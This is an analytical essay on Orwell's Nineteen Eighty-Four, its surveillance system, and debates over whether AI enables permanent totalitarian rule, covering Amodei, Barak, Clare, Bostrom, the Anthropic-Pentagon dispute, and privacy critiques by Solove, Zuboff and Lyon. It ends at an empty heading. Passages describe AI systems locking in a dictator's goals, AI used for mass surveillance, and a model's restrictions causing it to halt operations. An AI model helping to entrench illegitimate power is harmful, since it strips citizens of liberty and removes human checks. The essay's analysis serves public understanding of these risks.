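# Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four as a warning about AI surveillance

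## What Nineteen Eighty-Four describes

*Nineteen Eighty-Four*, also printed as *1984*, is George Orwell's 1949 novel about a state that watches its citizens for signs of disloyal thought. Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair (1903–1950), an English novelist and journalist. The phrases "Big Brother", "Thought Police" and "doublethink" come from the book, and people who warn that artificial intelligence will let governments watch everyone often borrow them. Orwell's state differs in several respects from how people commonly remember it, which affects how well the phrases fit AI surveillance.

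Nineteen Eighty-Four is set in Oceania, a superpower that includes Britain and the Americas and is always at war. The Party rules it in the name of Big Brother, a leader whom people know only as a face on posters and screens. The Inner Party, which gives the orders, has six million members, just under 2 per cent of the population. The Outer Party does the clerical and technical work. The proles, the working class below both, make up about 85 per cent of the population.

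Winston Smith, a thirty-nine-year-old clerk in the Outer Party, secretly hates the Party and starts a diary. He begins a forbidden love affair with Julia, a mechanic, and the two confide in O'Brien, an Inner Party official whom Winston takes for a fellow rebel. The Thought Police, the secret police who hunt for disloyal opinions, arrest the couple, and O'Brien, who has been deceiving them, tortures Winston in the Ministry of Love. The torture ends in Room 101, where prisoners face what they fear most. Threatened with rats, Winston begs O'Brien to set them on Julia instead. At the end of the book, he is out of prison and loves Big Brother.

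### The telescreen

Party members have a telescreen at home and more at work. It is a metal plaque in the wall, like a dull mirror, and it broadcasts news, military music and production figures all day. Winston can turn it down but cannot switch it off. At the same time, it picks up any sound above a very low whisper and, except in the dark, shows the police whatever is in its field of view.

A human officer of the Thought Police can connect to any screen at any moment, much as a switchboard operator could once listen in on a telephone call. How often the officers do this, and by what system, is "guesswork" to everyone else.

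The telescreen works because Party members cannot tell when they are being watched. Winston can never rule out that someone is looking, so he always behaves as if someone is. He keeps his back to the screen when he can, and puts on a look of quiet optimism before he has to face it. The police therefore get good behaviour from every Party member by watching only some of them. In the eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison on this principle, the panopticon, in which an inspector could look into any cell and no inmate could tell when he was looking. *The Digital Afterlife of Big Brother* (Hill, 2025) accordingly calls Big Brother's methods "panopticon surveillance".

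The threat of being watched stays credible only if people occasionally see proof of it. During the compulsory morning exercises, the instructress on the telescreen shouts at "6079 Smith W." to bend lower, and Winston breaks into a sweat. After his arrest he learns that the police had watched him for seven years and had put back the speck of dust he left on his diary to show whether anyone had moved it. O'Brien tells Winston and Julia that Inner Party members can turn off their telescreens, presses the switch on his own, and invites them to speak freely, but he later plays Winston a recording of the conversation.

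Orwell does not say how many watchers there are, but his population figures allow a rough estimate. The Inner Party's six million members are just under 2 per cent of Oceania's population, which is therefore a little over 300 million. About 45 million of these, or 15 per cent, belong to the Party. If each Party member had only one screen and one officer could follow ten screens at once, watching them around the clock in three shifts would take 13.5 million officers, more than twice the membership of the Inner Party. Winston thinks it conceivable that the Thought Police watch everybody all the time. That would be a very strange use of labour, and it is unnecessary because people cannot tell when they are being watched.

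### The people who do the watching

The novel has no computers, and no machine in it analyses what the telescreens pick up, although other machines do work with language. Winston dictates to a speakwrite, which turns speech into text, a versificator composes sentimental songs, and Julia services the machines that write novels. When Winston and Julia meet in a wood and a thrush begins to sing, he wonders about a hidden microphone and pictures a small, beetle-like man at the other end, listening intently to the bird. In the lane outside, Julia had feared that "one of those swine" might recognise a voice. Surveillance in the novel needs somebody on duty who pays attention and understands, a job that some people argue AI can now do.

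The first half of the plot depends on human watchers missing things. Winston writes his diary in an alcove that the telescreen in his flat happens not to cover. He and Julia arrange their first meeting in murmurs over canteen soup, then talk in a square full of telescreens, where the noise of a crowd hides their conversation. The watchers' greatest limitation is that they cannot observe thoughts directly. A telescreen is sensitive enough to pick up a heartbeat, but a person still has to decide why the heart is beating fast. Goldstein's book, the forbidden treatise that O'Brien sends to Winston, lists discovering what another person is thinking, against his will, as one of the two great problems the Party still has to solve. The Party's scientists study facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice to try to solve it.

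The Thought Police also use older methods. Censors open all letters, patrols check papers at railway stations, and someone counts how often each Party member attends the Community Centre. Above all, people inform on each other. The Party enrols children in the Spies, a youth troop, and gives them ear trumpets for listening at keyholes. Almost every week, a newspaper reports on a "child hero" who has denounced his parents. Winston's neighbour Parsons, an enthusiastic Party member, boasts that his seven-year-old daughter followed a stranger through the woods for two hours and handed him to a patrol because he wore unusual shoes. Winston is sure that Parsons is safe from arrest, but later meets him in the cells. Parsons's daughter had listened at the keyhole, heard him mutter "Down with Big Brother" in his sleep, and reported him.

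The Thought Police also set traps. Winston rents a room over a junk shop because he believes it has no telescreen, but one is hidden behind a picture, and the kindly shopkeeper is an officer of the Thought Police. O'Brien's conspiracy is a trap too. In both cases the police learn far more from Winston when he thinks he is alone or among friends than they could when he is facing a telescreen and controlling his expression.

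Goldstein's book describes the Thought Police as the only efficient thing in Oceania, a country where the lifts seldom work and razor blades run out for months. Henri Hein, a reader commenting on the economist Bryan Caplan's notes on the novel at Econlib, finds it hard to believe that a government that does everything else badly would run a good secret police. The objection is fair, but part of the answer is that the police get so much unpaid help from children and frightened colleagues that they don't need to be as good as their reputation.

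### The people nobody watches

Most of this does not touch the proles. The great majority have no telescreen at home. A few agents move among them, spreading rumours and picking out and killing the rare individual who might become dangerous. Under the slogan "Proles and animals are free", the Party otherwise leaves them alone with hard work, beer, football, a largely fraudulent lottery and songs from the versificator. It does not try to teach them its doctrine, and the ordinary police take little interest in crimes that proles commit against each other.

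Goldstein's book explains why the Party mostly watches its own members. The masses never revolt merely because they are oppressed, and they do not even notice their oppression so long as they have nothing to compare their lives with. The real dangers to the Party are a new group of able and ambitious people, and doubt in its own ranks. It therefore concentrates its surveillance on the 15 per cent who run the country and could conceivably take it over. Winston comes to put his hopes in the other 85 per cent for much the same reason, though he cannot think what would make them act. Citing the novel as a picture of a state that watches everybody leaves out most of that state's population.

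### Thoughtcrime and the control of memory

The police watch Party members for thoughtcrime, which means holding a forbidden belief. Oceania has no laws, and the purges mostly remove people who might offend in the future. Since the police cannot observe a belief, they look for signs of one, such as a nervous tic or a taste for walking alone. Looking doubtful when the screen announces a victory is an offence in itself, called facecrime.

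The Party wants to prevent forbidden thoughts, and fear of discovery may only make people hide them, so it also needs to control the evidence. Winston helps it do this in the Records Department of the Ministry of Truth. If Big Brother has predicted an attack in the wrong place, Winston rewrites the old speech to match what happened. When the Ministry of Plenty reports an output of 62 million pairs of boots after forecasting 145 million, he changes the forecast to 57 million so that the factories appear to have beaten it. He thinks it very likely that nobody made any boots at all. Printers then reissue the old newspaper with his correction, clerks destroy the original, and Winston drops his instructions into the "memory hole", a slot that leads to a furnace. He can also remove people from the record. When an official named Withers falls from favour, Winston replaces an article praising him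 with one about Comrade Ogilvy, a war hero he has invented.

People must also make their memories match the altered records. They do this through doublethink, which means holding two contradictory beliefs at once and accepting both. It includes forgetting a fact when the Party requires it and then forgetting that one has forgotten. One day the telescreen announces that the chocolate ration will fall from thirty grammes to twenty. The next day it reports demonstrations to thank Big Brother for raising it to twenty. Parsons believes this out of stupidity. Syme, a clever philologist who eats with Winston, believes it too, "in some more complex way". Winston wonders whether he is the only person left with a memory.

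Syme is working on the Party's longer-term remedy for thoughtcrime, an official language called Newspeak whose vocabulary shrinks every year. An appendix to the novel explains that a prefix turns "good" into "ungood", which makes "bad" unnecessary, and that "doubleplusgood" replaces words like "excellent" and "splendid". The word "free" survives, but only in the sense in which a dog is free from lice, so no one can use it to mean political freedom. Syme tells Winston that thoughtcrime will eventually be impossible because there will be no words for it, and he expects that by 2050 nobody alive will be able to understand their conversation. If he is right, the Party needs telescreens only until Newspeak has taken hold. Winston's own case is slight evidence against him, since Winston feels that life should not be like this long before he can say what is wrong with it. Syme soon disappears because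 he understood the system too well and talked about it too plainly.

### What the system is for

Goldstein's book is the nearest thing in the novel to a theory of surveillance. Its supposed author, Emmanuel Goldstein, is the Party's official arch-enemy, but O'Brien later tells Winston that he helped to write it, and that it is true as a description. The book argues that all earlier tyrannies were half-hearted, partly because no government had the means to watch its citizens constantly. Print made public opinion easier to manipulate, and film and radio made it easier still. Once a single television set could both receive and transmit, "private life came to an end". For the first time, a state could enforce uniform opinion as well as obedience.

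This gives the telescreen more importance than the rest of the novel supports. If the Party had telescreens but no informers, forged newspapers or torturers, it would rule over people like Winston, who hide their dissent by controlling their expressions. Elsewhere the book treats the daily falsification of the past as no less necessary to the regime than repression and espionage.

Goldstein also explains why such a regime might never fall. A ruling group loses power in only four ways: a foreign enemy conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or it loses the will to rule. The three superpowers cannot conquer one another and the proles will not rise. The remaining dangers are inside the Party, whose members are watched through telescreens.

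Winston still doesn't know what the Party wants, and he writes in his diary that he understands how but not why. In the Ministry of Love he guesses that the Party believes it rules people for their own good, and O'Brien punishes the answer with a jolt of pain. O'Brien explains that the Party wants power for its own sake, and that a ruler can be sure of his power over someone only by making him suffer. In a 1949 letter to Orwell that appears on Open Culture, Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*, called this philosophy sadism carried to its logical conclusion. Caplan finds the motive believable and thinks people seldom talk about the hunger for power because it sounds bad.

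O'Brien's answer also explains why the Party goes to so much trouble over one clerk. Julia had assured Winston that the police could make him say anything but could not make him believe it: "They can't get inside you." The Party uses Room 101 to prove her wrong. The telescreen can only find heretics, so O'Brien spends months working on Winston in person to change his mind.

### What Orwell drew on and what he meant

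Orwell drew much of Oceania from the 1930s and 1940s. He fought in the Spanish civil war and was shot in the throat in May 1937. Two months later, according to the IEA (the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London), he and his wife Eileen fled the country, under attack from both fascists and pro-Soviet communists. From 1941 he broadcast propaganda to India for the BBC while Eileen worked in the censorship department of the Ministry of Information. The Ministry of Truth seems to draw on both jobs. Caplan, on Econlib, traces the near-identical creeds of the three superpowers to the likeness between Nazism and Stalinism. He traces the Party's horror of foreigners to Stalin's habit of arresting anyone who had contacts abroad. Orwell also had a literary model in *We*, a Russian novel by Yevgeny Zamyatin that he had reviewed, in which people live in glass apartments.

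Orwell had been worrying about totalitarianism for years. In 1944 a reader, Noel Willmett, asked him whether totalitarianism and the worship of leaders were really on the rise, since they did not seem to be growing in Britain or the United States. In his reply, which the Daily Beast reprinted as *George Orwell's Letter On Why He Wrote '1984'* (2013), Orwell said he believed, or feared, that they were increasing in the world as a whole.

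In June 1949 Orwell wrote to Francis Henson, an American trade union official, that he did not think the society he had described would necessarily arrive, but that something like it could, allowing for the fact that the book was a satire. The IEA's *You Do Not Exist* (2024), a paper on the novel, nevertheless criticises him for believing that totalitarianism was inevitable. Orwell supported the Labour Party and had not meant to attack socialism. His target was the totalitarian thinking that he believed had taken root among intellectuals everywhere, and he had followed it to its logical end. He told Henson that he had set the story in Britain to make the point that English-speaking people were no better than anyone else, and that totalitarianism could win anywhere if nobody fought it.

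## The view that AI makes Orwell's state possible

Orwell thought that something like Oceania could arrive, but not that it was inevitable. Some people who write about the dangers of AI think such a state has since become much easier to build. They argue that every tyranny so far has had to pay people to watch the population, so it could watch only as much as it could afford. It also needed those people to cooperate, and some refused, leaked secrets or changed sides. If AI can do the watching, both limits disappear. A government could then control a whole country as closely as the Party controls its own members, and it might never lose power.

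### Paying the watchers and trusting them

If each human watcher followed ten people at once in an eight-hour shift, watching a million people around the clock would take 300,000 watchers, or almost one for every three people. The Party avoids most of this work by keeping people unsure when they are being watched and by ignoring the proles. A state with software that could transcribe and interpret speech would not need to rely on that uncertainty, and it could monitor the proles too.

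People's willingness to carry out a state's orders is harder to measure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He adds that an autocracy that ran on AI would not have those limits. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes the same point about officials. He imagines a datacentre full of AI tax inspectors who "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign" if a government sent them after its opponents.

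Winston forges newspapers for the Party while secretly hating it. If AI did his job, the Party could do without most of the Outer Party and would have fewer people to fear.

All this assumes that AI systems will do whatever the government tells them. Developers could instead train them to refuse, and Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude include a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. Barak approves of the aim but expects the safeguard to fail. An AI system inside a classified facility sees little of the outside world, so it usually cannot tell whether its task is part of a seizure of power. Military users will also press for models that refuse less. He also does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak state secrets. He would rather give strong AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee the government. An AI monitor could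 read classified files and then have its memory erased, and officials could not defeat it by giving it too many documents to read.

### How long such a state could last

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about permanent tyranny well before today's AI. In a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he quotes on Econlib, he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The estimate depends mainly on the number of independent countries. If that number does not fall, his figure is 0.1 per cent, and if it falls to one, his figure is 25 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since a world government leaves no room for independent countries. But Caplan also thinks that uniting the world's countries could be more dangerous than the threats they would unite against.

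In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treated the same outcome as comparable to human extinction. He called it an "enforced dystopia", a terrible and permanent world that a small group imposes on everyone else, and credited Orwell, among others, with raising the possibility.

Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published in 2024 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes the link to AI explicit. Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. No regime has come close. The Nazis ruled for 12 years and the Soviet communists for less than 80. Clare gives three reasons why totalitarian regimes fall: foreign enemies defeat them, their own people resist, or the leader dies and the successor changes course. A state with much better AI than its rivals could overpower them or force them to yield. AI surveillance could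 find resistance movements while they were still small. A dictator could also instruct an AI system to keep enforcing his policies after his death, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep its goals from changing. The Party's answer to the succession problem is Big Brother, who never dies because he may not exist, whereas the AI system Clare describes could actually give orders.

Clare estimates the risk over roughly the next century at 0.3 per cent, by multiplying a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. A companion newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, mentions Orwell only in its title. It cites Clare's estimate of "much less than 1%" alongside other people's estimates of up to 5 per cent.

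Clare's and Caplan's estimates are closer than they look, because a risk of 0.3 per cent a century, repeated for ten centuries, comes to about 3 per cent. But they do not cover quite the same outcomes, since Clare includes the case in which a regime locks itself into power in one large country and never conquers the rest. Clare's inputs are also guesses, as he says. He gives an attempt only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because he expects the rest of the world to fight back. If the chance were even, the risk for this century alone would be 3 per cent.

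### Amodei's list of dissenters

Amodei's essay describes the surveillance in more detail. It is about what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. In January 2026 he thought such a system could be only one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

Amodei thinks that a government with such a system could probably break into any computer in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications. If it could also build or take over enough recording devices, it could do the same with in-person conversations. It might then be able to list everyone who disagrees with it on any number of issues, including people who have never said so. That would come close to the mind-reading that the Party's scientists have not yet achieved. Winston hides his thoughts behind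 a look of quiet optimism, but this would be little protection against a system that had compared everything he had ever said.

Amodei hedges this forecast, and he cites no test of how well a model can infer political opinions that people keep to themselves. The list would certainly contain mistakes, but a government like the Party's, which arrests people for what they might do in future, could tolerate a great many.

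Other parts of Amodei's account resemble the Ministry of Love more than the telescreen. He expects that an AI companion that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions, and that a government could use such companions to brainwash much of its population. In the novel, O'Brien spends months brainwashing one man. Amodei also imagines swarms of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen.

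He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of governments and companies to worry about, because it combines advanced AI with an existing surveillance state. Democracies that are strong in AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might bypass those safeguards. AI companies are also on the list, which he admits is awkward for him to say.

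Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the United States government to record every conversation held in public. Until now the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could have sorted through them, but AI could transcribe them all and use them to infer most citizens' loyalties. He may be wrong about the law, since in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of a suspect's phone locations, partly because such a record reveals so much about a person's life. Amodei would rather not leave the matter to the courts, and he supports new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

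Amodei mentions the novel when he considers the objection that rival powers with equally good AI would hold each other back. He answers that the world might still divide into autocratic blocs, "as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*". None of them could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. Goldstein's book gives nearly the same explanation for the stability of Oceania and its two rivals. Caplan's 5 per cent does not cover this outcome because it involves no world government.

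Amodei's remedies include refusing to sell advanced chips to China and supplying AI to the armed forces of democracies. Both would suit his company, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and was selling to the Pentagon when he wrote the essay, and this is a reason to read that part with some care. He also calls for a ban on domestic mass surveillance with AI, and within weeks Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over that position.

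### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

Other writers have used the novel to describe a surveillance state that people build on purpose because they fear AI more than surveillance. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark sketches in his book *Life 3.0*. In the one called "1984", a surveillance state run by humans permanently prevents anyone from building superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research.

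The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what such a state might look like in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asks what would happen if somebody discovered a very easy way to cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use it whatever the punishment. The police would have to stop all of them in advance.

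Bostrom's solution is a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send video and sound to AI software, which classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them, and monitors the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name, like those of Oceania's ministries.

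Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This holds if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but narrowly fails at market exchange rates. There were about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the bill would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion) and 1.2 per cent at market rates (roughly $88 trillion). The market rate is arguably the fairer test, since cameras and computing sell at world prices.

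The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and the exact percentage matters less than the comparison with human labour. A state that used human watchers instead, three for every ten people, could match that cost only by paying each watcher about $467 a year.

80,000 Hours says it is a mistake to describe Bostrom as an advocate of global surveillance, as people sometimes do. Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and he declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But he counts protection against catastrophe as a considerable reason in favour, and points out that a government that waits for the danger to appear may have only days to build a system that takes years. One option he considers is to build it early and leave it mostly unused, though he concedes that this may itself make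 oppression more likely.

Caplan had criticized this reasoning eleven years earlier, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In the passage on Econlib, he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He adds that he has never lost sleep over it.

### Resistance, and the step from capability to use

Technology can also help people under government surveillance. Clare notes that new tools may make it easier to share information and support a resistance movement, and encryption already hides many private messages from the police. Bostrom's tag would get round encryption, because its cameras would capture whatever the wearer typed and read. Amodei argues more generally that defences will work only if the defenders have AI as powerful as the attacker's. Resistance would then depend on who controls the largest datacentres,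 and ordinary citizens don't control them.

That seems right for cyberattacks and drones, but hiding is sometimes much easier than seeking. For example, anyone can leave a phone at home. Bostrom's scheme deals with this only by making it illegal to take the tag off, so the AI is of little use until the state has enough power over its citizens to enforce that rule.

A government could also have the means of total surveillance and not use them. Clare allows for this, estimating only a one in four chance that anyone will try to entrench their rule. But Bostrom thinks a society could drift into full surveillance without ever choosing it, as collecting and analysing data becomes steadily easier. In a democracy, whether the government uses these means depends largely on what the law forbids and on who else can say no. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over these questions in February 2026.

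### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military was already using Claude on its classified networks, under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

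The two sides disagreed about what the law already prohibits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If so, "any lawful use" already excludes it and Anthropic's clause adds nothing. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some mass surveillance remains legal because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, so the dispute was over what the Pentagon might do in future.

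The government did much more than end a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Huamani (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

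Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures. Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'* (2026) reported that she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary and saboteur for disagreeing with it. Lin used the word to describe the punishment of an opinion, which is closer to thoughtcrime than to the telescreen. She said her ruling was not about whether the Pentagon should be free to use AI as it liked. In August she ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance".

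Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, where it lost two to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes from the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the 2018 law by openly holding customers to its terms of use.

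On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling against the other designation and the government-wide ban was still in effect when the appeals court ruled.

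Neither court has decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. Lin's March order left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier, so a clause like Anthropic's protects the public only if every capable supplier insists on one. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published on the day of Hegseth's deadline, Tegmark said basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to write the limits into law.

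## The view that Orwell gives the wrong picture

Amodei and Bostrom both imagine a government that sets out to watch everyone. Some scholars of privacy and the media think this image, which owes a lot to Orwell, draws attention to the wrong danger. Companies collect most of the data about people today, and that data can harm people even when they have nothing to hide and nobody is trying to control them.

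### Kafka's court

Americans were calling computer databases Orwellian long before modern AI. In 1974 the Supreme Court justice William Douglas wrote that "we live in an Orwellian age", and listed commercial credit bureaus alongside the CIA and the FBI. In *Privacy and Power* (2001), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that Big Brother was the wrong metaphor for the problem of databases.

People who think of Big Brother tend to equate privacy with secrecy, so the harm they picture is a watcher uncovering something hidden, which embarrasses the victim or makes him censor himself. But most of what databases contain is not secret. Few people hide their marital status, their hobbies or what car they drive, so a theory about exposed secrets cannot explain why anyone should mind a company recording these facts. Marketers also don't want to make everyone alike, because they make money by studying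 how people differ.

Solove proposed Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* instead. One morning officials tell Joseph K. that he is under arrest, but they do not know why, and then they leave. A hidden court has a file on him that he may not read. K. spends the rest of the book trying to learn the charge, while the court takes hardly any interest in him, and in the end two men take him away and execute him. Winston's situation is almost the opposite, because O'Brien studies him for seven years and then tortures him for months. Solove thought that databases put people in K.'s position. Clerks and routines make decisions from a file, without malice and often without much thought, and the person has no say. The file can also be accurate but misleading, since a record of an arrest for disorderly conduct looks the same whether the person was a vandal or a civil rights protester.

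Solove thinks the choice of metaphor matters because it affects the law. Courts that look for an exposed secret can miss other injuries. In one case he discusses, *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police sent shops a flyer that wrongly listed a man as an active shoplifter, and the man nearly lost his job. The Supreme Court rejected his privacy claim, reasoning that the police had only publicised an official act, his arrest.

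A recent Austrian case fits Kafka well. A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. When CK asked a second Austrian court to enforce that ruling, that court asked the EU's highest court what counts as meaningful information.

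In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she could not make sense of it. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. CK won a right to an explanation after litigation in three courts over a phone contract. Nobody had spied on her or cared what she thought, so hiding her opinions would not have helped.

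Sometimes even the people who apply a score cannot explain it. Mary Louis, an American tenant with a housing voucher, was refused a flat after the screening company SafeRent scored her application. An account in the AI Incident Database says the property manager who showed her the flat could not see why she would have any problem, and quotes a comment that even landlords do not know the details of the score. According to Fortune (2024), SafeRent argued in court that it was not responsible because the landlord made the final decision. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In a settlement in November 2024, the company agreed to stop scoring applicants who use housing vouchers.

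### What Solove changed, and what he conceded

The GDPR gave CK rights that Solove's Joseph K. lacked, but by 2024 Solove had come to doubt that such rights are the answer. *Kafka in the Age of AI*, which he wrote with Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, still takes Kafka as a guide to the problem but rejects the usual remedy of giving people control over their data through notices, consent forms and rights of access or deletion. It argues that nobody has time to manage their data at hundreds of companies, and that Kafka's characters give power away when they have it. In a parable within *The Trial*, a man waits at an open gate until he dies because a doorkeeper advises him not to go in. Solove and Hartzog think people behave similarly when they click "accept", and then blame themselves if a company misuses their data.

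AI adds a problem that consent forms can't solve. A model scores one person using patterns learned from millions of others, so deleting her data does little to change how it scores people like her. Solove and Hartzog would rather put duties on organisations, including a duty not to act against the interests of people who trust them with their data. They welcome the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and restricts others. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but in July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027, so people in CK's position still have to rely mainly on their individual rights.

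The article's argument about human nature is weaker than its point about other people's data. Someone who clicks "accept" because every bank and phone company demands it has no real alternative, and CK did not submit at all. The point about other people's data would hold even if everyone were as stubborn as she was.

None of this rules out using Orwell to understand police surveillance. In 2001 Solove accepted that the Big Brother metaphor had been "quite useful" for understanding government searches, and called it indispensable to debates about the Fourth Amendment, which limits them. He repeated the concession in a 2011 essay, quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Secrecy and Personal Privacy*, writing that the metaphor "might be apt" for law enforcement's monitoring of citizens. Amodei's warning is about exactly that kind of monitoring, so Solove's objection does not refute it.

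One of his original reasons for dropping Orwell is also weaker now. He argued that being recorded by a computer was less invasive than being watched by a person because a computer, like an insect on the wall, passes no judgement. That was reasonable in 2001, but software that can read a message and decide whether its author is disloyal does pass judgement, and the state can act on it.

### Companies, customers and neighbours

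Even if the police can use Orwell's methods, they do a small share of the surveillance. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, made this objection in an essay for *Time* on the novel's seventieth anniversary in 2019. She wrote that Orwell taught people to expect mass surveillance from the state, so they failed to notice when companies built it.

She calls the companies' business "surveillance capitalism" and dates it to Google in 2000. A company records what people do and uses some of the data to improve its service. It turns the rest into predictions of their behaviour and sells these to other businesses, at first to advertisers and later to insurers, retailers and many others. The safest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so the company also learns to steer people. Her example is Pokémon Go, a 2016 game in which players walk around real streets to catch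 imaginary creatures. The game led players to businesses such as McDonald's, which paid for each visit.

Zuboff contrasts this power, which she calls "instrumentarian", with totalitarian power. A totalitarian state uses terror to take possession of people's souls. Those who hold instrumentarian power have no interest in people's souls and do not need to hurt them. In a passage from her book reprinted in Outlook Business' *All-seeing glass eye*, she describes this power as "replacing the engineering of souls with the engineering of behavior". Oceania fits her account of totalitarianism. O'Brien could have shot Winston as soon as he confessed, but the Party wanted him to believe. A company that sells footfall would only need him to go into McDonald's, even if he hated it.

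She probably overrates how well the steering works. In a 2012 Facebook experiment, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their moods would change. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. An effect of that size is useful to a company with a billion users, but it is far from the control that O'Brien achieves. Her description of how people are recorded, however, is not exaggerated.

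David Lyon, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, adds that ordinary people take part in surveillance. Lyon (2017), in *Surveillance Culture*, gives three reasons why they put up with being watched: familiarity, fear and fun. They are used to loyalty cards and cameras, they worry about terrorism, and they enjoy social media. They also watch others and themselves. They fit dashcams to record other drivers, look up strangers online, and wear devices that count their heartbeats. In Orwell's novel, the state imposes the telescreen on people from outside, and Lyon thinks this leaves out too much of modern life.

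In the preface to *The Culture of Surveillance*, Lyon (2018) says he wanted to "wean people away from George Orwell". He recommends Dave Eggers's 2013 novel *The Circle*, about an internet company whose staff cheerfully give up their privacy and press everyone else to do the same. The novel is a good choice, but it still draws on Orwell, since the company's slogans, such as "Secrets are lies", imitate the Party's.

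Lyon's contrast is also a little unfair to Orwell, who did imagine ordinary people watching each other. Parsons's daughter follows a stranger through the woods for fun, though Oceania has no private business that profits from her work. Lyon is careful not to treat participation as free choice. In *Exploring Surveillance Culture* (2018), he notes that people often join highly surveillant systems because they have few alternatives.

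### How commercial data reaches the government

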